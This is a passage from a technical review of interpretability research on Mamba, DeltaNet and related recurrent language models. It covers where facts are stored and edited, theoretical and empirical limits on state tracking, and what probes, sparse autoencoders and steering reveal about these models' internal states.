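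Models that read in both directions allow a better test of whether the early site depends on left-to-right prediction. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied transformers that learn to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. It compared two of these, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models matched in size and depth, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 respectively. All four models had the early site, mainly in the MLPs at the subject's last token. Dream may have inherited it, because its training started from Qwen2.5's weights. But LLaDA was trained from scratch, so its early site shows that left-to-right prediction isn't necessary.

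Reading order may still affect how concentrated recall is. The early site was weaker and more diffuse in the two bidirectional models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. But reading order can't be the only influence, because left-to-right transformers also differ from one another. *Moir* (2026) found the most concentrated recall in Qwen3 and the least in OLMo2. It also chose layers 6 to 11 for editing in the base version of Qwen3-8B but layers 12 to 17 in the instruction-tuned version, which has the same architecture. The bidirectional models, LLaDA and Dream, are transformers, so a bidirectional Mamba would be a closer test of the original conjecture.

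### What a successful edit shows

The best-known objection to using localization as a guide for editing comes from a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the study found that the location causal tracing gives for a fact predicts almost nothing about where an edit will succeed. Endy and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that early to middle layers are generally good places to insert facts. The two readings are compatible, because if those layers suit nearly every fact, tracing a particular fact adds little to the choice of where to edit it.

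In Mamba, tracing correctly indicated that edits should work at the subject's last token before the late layers, but it was a poor guide to which matrix to edit. Similarly, Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing their bidirectional models only partly overlapped with the traced site, so they chose the layers by testing edits directly.

An edit can work in many places because it doesn't have to change the weights that store the original fact. The residual stream is a sum, so any layer before the model reads out the subject's attributes can add a vector that later layers decode as "England". The association with France could remain in another layer's weights. Edits to three different matrices succeed across many layers of Mamba, which is easier to explain this way than by supposing that each matrix stores the fact.

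Studies of edited transformers provide more direct evidence. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a single mask that switches off some of the weights changed by ROME and by MEMIT, a related method that spreads edits over several layers. The mask reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of new ones. Keeping the mask active during editing reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%. The paper concludes that edits suppress old knowledge instead of overwriting it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) found that attention in the middle and late layers, not the edited MLP, contributed most of the shift towards the new answer. Nobody appears to have examined edits to Mamba this way.

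The tests also set a fairly low standard for learning a new fact. As *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, newer benchmarks check whether an edit carries over to related facts and multi-step questions. If a model is edited to say that Macron is president of England, for example, it should also name London as the capital of the country he leads. Edited models also do worse on natural questions, on free-form answers and after many successive edits. Sharma and colleagues measured only efficacy, generalization and specificity, so their results don't show whether Mamba can reason with an inserted fact.

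How well an edit works also depends on the length of the answer. Park and Jo found that edits worked about equally well in bidirectional and left-to-right models when the answer was a single token, as most CounterFact answers are, but deteriorated much faster in the bidirectional models as answers got longer. The bidirectional models fill in an answer over several steps, and the edit had been optimized only for the first, when the whole answer was still masked. Including partly filled answers in the optimization restored much of the performance. Edits can therefore work better in one model than in another even when the best place to edit is the same in both.

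### Editing recurrent and hybrid models since 2024

No known later study edits facts in the weights of a recurrent layer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still describes the standard approach as changing MLP weights in the early layers of transformers. The closest work on a hybrid model is *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), which applies MEMIT to Qwen-3.5. But MEMIT edits that model's MLPs, so even a successful edit would not show whether its recurrent layers can store a new fact.

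Methods developed for one transformer don't always work on another. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Ananth K S, 2026) re-examined a method that restricts edits to directions meant to leave existing knowledge unchanged. The method performed as reported on the original models, but its theoretical guarantees were sensitive to the architecture and the number of edits. ROME's success on Mamba-2.8b is therefore limited evidence that it would work on Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, whose layers compute keys, gates and step sizes differently.

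## Tracking entities, positions and changing states

Many texts describe a situation that changes, and working out the current situation from the sequence of changes is called state tracking. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with objects in boxes. The apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1 and the jar in Box 2. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. The model must complete "Box 1 contains the". No sentence lists the peach, the watch and the apple together, so looking up one stored pair isn't enough.

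The claim that a model's state "tracks" the boxes can mean three things:

- The architecture can compute the contents of each box, given suitable weights.
- A probe can read the contents from a trained model's activations.
- The model uses that information when it answers.

Each claim needs its own evidence.

### Five boxes and arbitrary swaps

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) contains the best-known result on what these architectures can compute. To illustrate, suppose five boxes hold one object each and every sentence swaps the contents of two boxes. There are 120 possible arrangements, and the order of the swaps matters. If the first three boxes hold A, B and C, swapping boxes 1 and 2 and then boxes 2 and 3 gives B, C, A. Reversing the order of the swaps gives C, A, B.

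The argument that Mamba can't track such swaps in general has three premises:

1. Composing arbitrary permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Barrington proved this in 1989.
2. Circuits in the class TC⁰ can reproduce any Mamba model with a fixed number of layers. These circuits have the same depth for inputs of every length, their size grows only polynomially, and their gates can test whether at least k of their inputs are 1.
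3. TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹.

It follows that no Mamba model of fixed depth can track the boxes through every sequence of swaps of every length.

The second premise is Merrill and colleagues' own contribution. In the unrolled form behind the implicit attention matrix, each state is a sum of past writes multiplied by retention factors, all of which can be computed from the layer's input. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply or add a long list of numbers, so it can compute each state without first computing the earlier ones. The proof allows the numbers' precision to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

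The third premise is unproven. Complexity theorists widely believe it, but nobody has shown that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. If the two classes were equal, the conclusion would not follow.

The "illusion" in the title is the idea that recurrence gives these models an advantage over transformers, whose computations also fall within TC⁰. The result does not mean that the recurrent state is empty or useless. It applies to the hardest cases at unlimited length, so a model with enough layers could still track the boxes through, say, 50 swaps. It also applies only to a single pass through the text. Tang and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers partly overcome the limit by writing out intermediate steps.

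In experiments, Mamba, S4 and transformers all failed to learn to compose permutations with a fixed number of layers, while a simple nonlinear recurrent network learned to with one. The same models also struggled on easier tracking problems that the theorem doesn't rule out, so it can't account for all their failures. A modified state-space model also learned to compose permutations with one layer. Its input selects a full matrix that multiplies the state and can move content from one entry to another, whereas Mamba only rescales each entry separately.

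### Parity and negative retention factors

Standard Mamba fails at an even simpler task on long inputs. In this task, a coin switches between two boxes at every 1 in the input and stays put at every 0. To find the coin, the model only needs to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, called their parity. Parity lies within TC⁰, so the previous argument doesn't apply.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that positive retention factors are the obstacle. Consider an input made only of 1s. With a fixed positive factor, a state entry that starts at zero moves steadily in one direction, either towards a limit or without bound. The correct answer, however, keeps alternating. The table compares a channel with a retention factor of 0.9 and a writing strength of 1 with a repaired channel:

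| Number of 1s | Retention factor 0.9 | Repaired channel | Correct parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 9.99973 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 9.99976 | 1 | 1 |

The last two states in the second column would be identical if stored as 16-bit numbers, so no readout could distinguish odd from even. With a retention factor of exactly 1, the channel could count the 1s instead, but the count would need more and more bits, and the readout would have to compute its remainder after division by 2. Such a counter fits within the growing precision that Merrill and colleagues assume, but not within the fixed precision of real hardware, which Grazzi and colleagues assume.

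The repaired channel leaves its state alone at a 0 and applies this update at a 1:

h_t = −h_(t−1) + 1

The state then alternates between 0 and 1. Multiplying by −1 is the essential step, because a state that started at 1 and changed sign at every 1 in the input would record parity just as well.

The theorem also covers layers that multiply the state by a matrix. For these layers, its condition applies to the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix scales the directions it does not rotate. A linear recurrent model with finitely many layers and fixed precision can solve parity at every length only if some input gives some layer a negative or complex eigenvalue. Mamba's eigenvalues are its retention factors, and the exponential in their formula keeps them positive.

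Grazzi and colleagues extended the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] and trained on strings of up to 40 bits. On strings of 40 to 256 bits, accuracy rose from chance to 100%. They also pretrained modified versions of Mamba and DeltaNet with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and these modelled language about as well as the originals.

A model that fails at unlimited length may still succeed on short inputs. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained ordinary four-layer Mamba models on 40-bit strings, and a probe then read the running parity from the last layer with 98.7% accuracy. Grazzi and colleagues' unmodified models did no better than guessing, so success on short inputs may depend on the training setup.

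Negative factors alone let DeltaNet swap the contents of two boxes, but not Mamba, which still rescales each state entry separately. Suppose a DeltaNet layer stores 2 under the key (1, 0) for one box and 5 under (0, 1) for the other, so its state is (2, 5). It then applies the delta rule with the key (0.71, −0.71) and a new value of zero. With β = 1, the state becomes (3.5, 3.5), so both boxes hold the average and the model can no longer tell them apart. With β = 2, the state becomes (5, 2), which is an exact swap. The eigenvalue along that key is 1 − β, or −1 for the swap. Standard DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can't make the swap in one step.

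Tracking a coin that moves one box at a time around a ring of three requires counting in threes. Grazzi and colleagues prove that this needs state-update matrices that aren't triangular, which rules out Mamba's separate scaling factors even when they can be negative. The rotation in Mamba-3 addresses both this problem and the need for negative factors. Rotating the state by 180 degrees multiplies it by −1, and rotating it by 120 degrees returns it to its starting point after three steps. Mishra and colleagues instead applied a nonlinear function at every update. Their layers tracked permutations of three objects perfectly, even beyond the training length, but nonlinear updates prevent a model from processing a text's tokens in parallel during training.

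### Tracking variables in code and pieces on a board

Most of these experiments gave the model the correct state after every step, whereas a language model learns only from predicting the next token. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns permutations into Python sessions so that models can be trained on them by next-token prediction. Each command reshuffles five variables, and an occasional print statement reveals part of the result. To predict the printed value, the model has to follow the shuffles from the start.

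Siems and colleagues trained models of 280 million parameters on sessions of up to 64 commands, with a print statement after every one to eight commands. DeltaNet with the range [−1, 1] learned the task and handled longer sessions in all five training runs. DeltaNet with the range [0, 1] and a transformer did not. They also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, which lost track as the print statements became rarer. With full permutations, it failed unless a print statement followed every command.

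Real programs are harder to track because some changes are hidden. For example, a program might swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. An observer should then give each arrangement a probability of 0.5. If a print statement later shows that no swap took place, the probability of the swapped arrangement should become 0 and that of the original should return to 1. A linear update can set the first to 0, but restoring the second to 1 requires dividing by the total, which is not a linear operation. Without that division, the remaining number halves every round and is below a billionth after 30 rounds. The readout can correct for this only until the number becomes too small to store. Siems and colleagues conclude that linear recurrent networks can be worse than nonlinear ones at such tasks.

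Chess also tests state tracking. Merrill and colleagues prove that when each move lists only its source and target squares, tracking the board is as hard as tracking five objects as they are shuffled. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained models on 10 million human games in this notation. After every move, a model had to predict 75 labels, including the contents of all 64 squares and the castling rights. A prediction counted only if every label was right.

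On new human games, the largest models (about 35 to 43 million parameters), including a transformer, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, were right 99.95% to 99.99% of the time. Mamba-2 also came close to perfect at that size. This doesn't contradict the theory, since human games are short and follow familiar patterns. When the moves were legal but random, accuracy at the same game lengths fell to between 96.6% and 99.0%. On random games of natural length, which are longer, the best model reached only about 80%, and the largest Gated DeltaNet fell to 61.2%, from 98.7% on the shorter random games.

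More flexible state updates generally helped on random games. Mamba-3 beat Mamba-2 by 3 to 13 points at matched game lengths, although the two differ in more than the rotation. Gated DeltaNet with and without negative eigenvalues is the fairest comparison, because both versions have the same number of parameters. Negative eigenvalues helped at the three smaller sizes, but at the largest size the version without them scored 0.15 points higher. Negative eigenvalues therefore matter less in practice than one might expect from the parity theorem, at least over the length of a chess game.

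### What probes find

High accuracy on a board doesn't show how a model represents it. Much of the research on these representations uses Othello, a game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Early probes of a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves classified each square as black, white or empty, and the linear ones did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to mine, yours and empty, from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes then did well.

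The activations were the same kind in both cases, so the difference came from what the probe was trained to predict. Turning "mine" into "black" requires combining it with whose turn it is, and a linear function can't do this. In a later replication, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found linear probe accuracies of 74.5% for black and white and 98.6% for mine and theirs. The black-and-white accuracy was lower than the paper's estimate of how well one could guess the board from where players had placed discs, without working out any flips. These results are for a transformer, so they leave open whether a Mamba model trained on Othello represents the board similarly, and whether that representation would be in its residual stream or its recurrent state.

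The choice of readout matters at least as much for recurrent states. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tried to classify whole sentences from the activations of Mamba-130M. One readout was the recurrent state at the end of the sentence, and the others used the model's outputs at individual tokens. The researchers trained a small classifier on each readout to judge whether a film review is positive, and another to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They scored the grammar task with a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

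| Readout | Sentiment accuracy | Acceptability correlation | Average similarity of two sentences' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final recurrent state | 79.0% | 0.000 | 0.9992 |
| Outputs at the end of each 32-token block | 80.5% | 0.246 | 0.9999 |
| Outputs averaged over all tokens | 84.4% | 0.253 | 0.9966 |

For acceptability, the classifier trained on the recurrent state put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the cosine similarity in the last column, which was measured on a separate set of sentence pairs. They argue that if all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the classifier receives nearly constant input.

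Their own results suggest this isn't the full explanation. The block outputs are even more alike than the recurrent states, yet a classifier trained on them picks up some information about acceptability. The recurrent state also supports 79% accuracy on sentiment, so it isn't effectively constant. A high cosine similarity can mean only that all the vectors share a large component. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but the second number still separates them.

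The readout also discarded information, because Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 numbers Mamba stores per channel into one. Swapping a 1 and a −1 within a channel, for example, leaves the average unchanged. The swap can still change the model's output, because Mamba reads those entries with weights C_t that vary from token to token. The failed probe is therefore better evidence of a poor readout than of missing information, though it doesn't establish that the state contains information about acceptability either.

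Probes that keep the whole state have done better. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) gave Mamba lists of people and their professions, with 20 possible professions, and trained a linear probe on each layer's full state after the target entry. When the lists were "flagged" rather than "unflagged", the probes recovered the target's profession more accurately and from much earlier layers, and the model also retrieved it better. The paper concludes that retrieval fails because the model stores the target poorly, not because it can't read it out. But low probe accuracy could also reflect the limits of a linear probe.

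Results also depend on which part of the model a probe reads. Wang and Reid's state lens outperformed their residual-stream lens in Mamba-2. It also did better on five of six kinds of task in the original Mamba, and on five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in another. The sum of the two readouts outperformed the residual-stream lens alone on all six kinds in both Mamba and Mamba-2.

### From readable to used

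A common way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much the model's performance drops. Jiang shows that this removal often leaves the information in place. Suppose a model stores a number y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but both the model and a new probe can still read y from the second. In the Mamba models trained on parity, a new probe trained after the deletion scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before it.

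Jiang therefore removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until linear probes fell to chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. As a control, he removed equally many random directions. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the models lost, averaged over four training runs. For bracket depth, where removing many random directions is harmful in itself, it uses 32 directions:

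| Model and task | Directions removed, on average | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, parity | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Mamba-2, parity | 66 | 97% | 0% |
| Mamba, permutations of three objects | 97 | 97% | 1% |
| Mamba-2, permutations of three objects | 77 | 98% | 2% |
| Mamba, depth of nested brackets | 32 | 56% | 3% |
| Mamba-2, depth of nested brackets | 32 | 67% | 1% |

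In most cases, the models depend on the tracked quantity that the probes detect. Mamba on parity is the exception. In one run, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance, but the model still solved the task as well as before. It may have stored parity in a nonlinear form, or outside the residual stream at that layer. Jiang probed and deleted directions only in the residual stream, so parity could have survived in a recurrent state.

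Removing the short convolution lowered Mamba's accuracy by 12.6 points on permutations and 6.8 points on parity, but had no significant effect on bracket depth. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a model can find it by counting.

### Updating while reading or assembling the answer later

A model that uses the contents of Box 1 could have worked them out by updating every box as it read, or by gathering the relevant events only after reaching the question. Tang and colleagues tested these possibilities in three transformer language models: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

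Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the residual stream at the last word of the question. Global probes predicted the location of each object, whichever box the question was about. Local probes predicted only whether an object was in the box in question. For objects mentioned in the text, CodeLlama's global probes stayed below 30% accuracy (guessing gives about 12%), while its local probes reached nearly 90% (guessing gives 50%). If the model applied the changes one after another from layer to layer, the box's earlier contents should also become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they didn't. Tang and colleagues conclude that these models gather the relevant events in parallel after the question appears.

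This shortcut can cause errors. The models handle "remove" by tagging the object, which suppresses it as an answer. The tag isn't tied to a particular box, so removing a jar from Box 2 could also suppress a jar in Box 3. Tang and colleagues confirmed several failures expected from such a tag, and cancelling the tag partly fixed them.

The models also locate objects by position. One group of attention heads passes an object's place in the order of mention, rather than its identity, to the next group. The name-swapping experiments on mamba-370m showed no evidence of such a positional code, since a name's average vector worked equally well in any of the first three positions, but that task involved no changes of state.

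None of this necessarily applies to recurrent models. A transformer can work out a box's contents after reading the question, because its KV cache still has an entry for every token of the story. A purely recurrent model keeps only its recurrent states and the last few inputs to its convolutions, so it must store something about every box before the question arrives. It could store each box's current contents or a list of events, such as "watch into Box 1", to combine later.

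There is good evidence that one recurrent model updates its state as it reads. Siems and colleagues examined the DeltaNet that had learned to follow shuffled variables. One head in layer 12 set β close to 2, the value that produces an exact swap, at most steps, and no other head did so consistently. Its keys also varied along far fewer directions than those of other heads. The researchers then reduced the range of β in each head of that layer in turn, so that the head's eigenvalues could no longer be negative. Accuracy fell only when they restricted this one head. Since β acts on the state as the model reads each command, the head carries out the shuffles as they arrive. But this model was trained only on shuffling sessions like these, where every command specifies the change in full.

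Two stories with the same ending could help test whether a recurrent model trained on ordinary text updates an object's location as it reads or stores the events. In one, an apple is in Box 1 from the start. In the other, it starts in Box 0 and moves to Box 1. A researcher could train a probe to predict the apple's location from the recurrent state after stories of the first kind, then test it after stories of the second. If the model updates the location as it reads, the probe should output Box 1. If the model stores events, the state should still link the apple to Box 0, and deleting the record of the move should make the model answer Box 0.

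## Features found in activations and in the state

To train a probe, a researcher must first choose a property to look for, such as the location of an apple. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher instead starts by breaking the model's activations down into recurring patterns, then tries to find out what each pattern responds to.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents in its activations, such as "this text is about food". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

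A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually orthogonal directions, but a language model presumably represents many more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models give features slightly overlapping directions, which does little harm if few features are active at once. Suppose a model fits three features into two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. Overlapping keys in an associative memory interfere in the same way.

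A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its one hidden layer is much wider than its input. For an activation vector x, it computes

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = Σ f_i d_i

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, e_i is the direction that detects feature i, and d_i is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty on the strengths f_i that keeps most of them at zero for any one token. Training does not ensure that a feature makes sense to a person or that the model uses it.

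In a recurrent model, how to interpret an autoencoder's features depends on which activations it receives. The residual stream at a token is a vector for that token, so a researcher can interpret a feature by looking at the tokens where it is active. The recurrent state of a Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 head is a matrix built up over many tokens. A pattern in that matrix may come from any of them, and it affects the output only if a later query reads it. A "feature of the state" can also mean a pattern in either the accumulated matrix or a single write.

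### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

Besides tracing the induction circuit in Mamba-130M, Wang and colleagues compared the features of its residual stream with those of Pythia-160M. They trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features for each of Mamba's 24 layers and Pythia's 12. They ran both models on the same million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature activated at each token. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the Mamba features for the one whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

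They repeated the search with two other sets of features to see how high a correlation one could expect:

| Pythia features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| New autoencoders for the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from the autoencoders, which don't find exactly the same features twice. Changing the architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than retraining Pythia does. The real difference may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates for each match.

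With about 590,000 candidates, some features might match well by chance. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues matched individual neurons in Pythia's MLPs with channels in Mamba and found almost no similarity. This suggests that searching for the best match doesn't produce high correlations by itself, although there are far fewer neurons than autoencoder features. Two features can also match just because both respond to the same token. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and those with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Even a network with random weights might yield such features if its residual stream preserves the identity of the current token. Wang and colleagues don't report results for an untrained Mamba, which would be a good control.

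The researchers tried to cancel out the effect of simple features by subtracting each feature's correlation with the second Pythia from its correlation with Mamba. The difference was close to zero for over 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. Single-token features also produce differences near zero, so more complex features are more informative. The correlations for these complex features mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. A moderate correlation doesn't mean that two complex features differ in meaning, since both can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Features with correlations below about 0.2 usually had no recognizable meaning.

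Matched features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 would typically match one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The results for a small RWKV model were similar, with slightly lower correlations.

By contrast, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* reports that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba-130M and GPT-2. The two results are hard to compare because this study used GPT-2 and Mamba models trained on different text, and its autoencoders compressed each activation vector from 768 numbers to 230. That is too few to separate many overlapping features.

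### A dictionary shaped like writes to the state

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the recurrent state, mainly in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where each Gated DeltaNet head has a state of 128 × 128 numbers. The head always writes an outer product of a value and a key, so Young required every dictionary entry, or atom, to be an outer product v_i w_iᵀ. Because an atom has the same form as a write, a researcher can replace one with the other. Each atom also takes only 256 numbers, whereas an ordinary autoencoder that treated the state as one long vector would learn atoms that are arbitrary matrices of 16,384 numbers.

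Despite its name, WriteSAE learns to reconstruct the accumulated state, not the individual writes. In the head Young studied most closely, 316 of the 2,048 atoms were active at least once on held-out text.

In the main test, Young removed the head's own write at one token, inserted the most active atom at the strength the autoencoder gave it, and let the model continue. The outcome measure was KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. Young compared this with deleting the write and with inserting a random atom at the same strength. The learned atom did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B and at 88.1% of 2,500 positions in Mamba-2-370M. These are the median divergences, with the last column calculated from them:

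| Model and layer | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Reduction compared with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 29% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 40% |

Doing less damage than deletion is a fairly low standard. In layers 1 and 17, substituting the atom for the original write still does more than 70% as much damage as deleting the write, so the atom is only a partial replacement.

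It's also unclear whether the atoms succeed because they resemble the writes they replace. In layer 9, atoms that resembled the head's writes beat deletion 91.4% of the time, and the other atoms did so 89.0% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.24). One atom that was almost orthogonal to the writes did well at its usual low strength, but when Young scaled it up to the size of a normal write, it did 13 times as much damage as deletion. Substituting a very weak atom is nearly the same as deleting the write, so even a small correction in the right direction counts as a success.

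Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder and reduced each of its dictionary entries to the closest outer product. In layer 9 of Qwen, WriteSAE's specially shaped dictionary did no better than this version, beating deletion 91.3% of the time compared with 91.4%. WriteSAE did better in Mamba-2, with 82.9% against 76.3%. Neither method reached 50% in RWKV-7.

Young argues that atoms align better with Gated DeltaNet's writes than with Mamba-2's because Mamba-2 makes diagonal updates. But a Mamba-2 head also writes an outer product, of x and B, so the form of the write can't explain the difference in alignment. The two architectures differ in how they treat the old state.

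### Predicting the effect of a write

Young also derives a formula for how adding an atom to the state changes the logit of a particular token later on:

change ≈ ε · G · (w_i · q) · (v_i · u)

Here ε is the strength of the added atom, G is the product of the retention factors since the atom was added, and q is the later query. The vector u is the direction in the head's output that raises the token's logit. If ε is 1, G is the product of three retention factors of 0.9, and the two dot products are 0.5 and 2, the logit rises by 0.73. The formula leaves out erasing by later writes, so it works best when w_i is nearly orthogonal to later keys.

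For eight atoms in one head, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes. It was much less accurate when Young used it to choose directions to write at a single token. The logit then moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. In Mamba-2 and a larger Qwen model, the formula did slightly worse than always predicting the average change.

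Stronger edits could change the generated text. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive tokens, each time at three times the normal write size. When the target was a token that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, it appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third without the edit. Exactly 300 of all 1,200 trials succeeded (25%), so the target never appeared in the other 900, which used other kinds of target.

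This experiment tests the formula, not the learned features, because the directions came from the model's output weights. Paulo and colleagues had already steered the recurrent states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024, although Young describes this experiment as the first known steering intervention of its kind in a recurrent layer. A more direct test of a feature subtracted one learned atom from the state wherever that atom was active, which lowered the probability of the token it affected most by about 11%.

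In Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than in the smaller model. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an atom can replace a write. When Young retrained the autoencoder from another random seed, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared in nearly the same direction, so the dictionary is better seen as one of many possible decompositions than as a list of what the state contains. The study is a single-author preprint.

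### Transcoders and the "hunger" circuit

An autoencoder shows which features are present but not how a layer computes them. A transcoder is a similar sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input as a sum of feature directions. Researchers usually train transcoders on a transformer's MLPs. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, a blog post, applies them to whole Mamba layers because Mamba has no separate MLPs. These transcoders receive only the current token's residual stream, although the layer's output also depends on earlier tokens. The features therefore don't show which part of the output came through the recurrence.

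To trace a circuit, the researcher starts from an active feature and works backwards. An earlier feature at the same token contributes its strength times the dot product of its output direction and the later feature's detecting direction. For example, a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6.

Contributions from other tokens have to pass through the recurrence, so the post uses the implicit attention matrix. The contribution of one channel at token s to a feature at token t is

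α_ts · x_s · m

where α_ts is the channel's weight for that pair of tokens, x_s is its input at token s, and m is how strongly the feature responds to the channel's output. The researcher can then continue backwards from token s.

The post treats the gate and the short convolution as simple scaling by the ratio of each value after the step to its value before. It justifies this for the convolution by assuming that the recurrence does most of the mixing between tokens, but the convolution is essential to Mamba-130M's induction circuit.

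The example model is a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited" and "happy". After "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 becomes active at the last token. Artificially switching this feature on after "I'm so" alone changes the top prediction to "hungry". In the post's example stories, switching it on steers the plot towards food and cooking.

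Tracing backwards from the feature leads to channel 920 in layer 0, which carries information from "eat" to the last token. The experiments verify only that the feature affects the output, although the post calls the whole circuit causally verified. The link from "eat" through channel 920 rests on attribution. One could test it by setting that channel's weight for "eat" to zero and checking whether the feature switches off. The experiments also don't include switching the feature off on the breakfast prompt, so the model may have other ways to predict "hungry".

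### A bottleneck in the step size

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* reports an average gain of 8.27% from steering, which multiplies selected activations by fixed numbers. The conference abstract gives this average for five models and six benchmarks, but the longer version reports seven models. The steering targets a supposed bottleneck in layer 20 of Mamba-130M.

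To find the bottleneck, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* split the model's weights into components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. It measured each layer's entropy, which is high when influence is spread evenly over many components. Entropy was 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.02 in layer 19 and 0.92 in layer 21. The paper interprets this peak as varied information passing through a narrow set of parameters. But high entropy would more naturally suggest a broad set, and the paper's conference slides associate low entropy with a bottleneck.

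The study attributes much of the bottleneck to the bias in the formula for the step size, Δ_t = softplus(w · x_t + bias). Removing this bias in layer 20 changed 45% of the model's predictions. A small change in the bias can greatly affect memory. For example, if the sum inside softplus is −4.6, the step size is 0.01, and a state entry with A = −1 keeps 37% of its value after 100 tokens. Raising the bias by 1 increases the step size to 0.027, and the entry keeps 7%.

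The bias is therefore plausibly important, but the paper also concludes that Mamba can't adapt its time scale to the input because the bias is fixed after training. This is wrong, since the term w · x_t changes the step size at every token.

The study found similar bottlenecks in larger models, including layer 40 of 48 in mamba-370m. This is either the same layer as the bottleneck in the indirect-object circuit or the one after it, depending on how the study numbers layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call the circuit's bottleneck layer 39, but they count from zero, so it is the fortieth layer. The bottleneck study also counts from zero in Mamba-130M, but it gives layer 40 of mamba-370m a relative depth of 83.3%, or 40/48, which would fit counting from one. Even if the layers are the same, the two studies may have found different functions, because one found the layer by patching names and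 the other by measuring parameters.

### Do better scores confirm the explanation?

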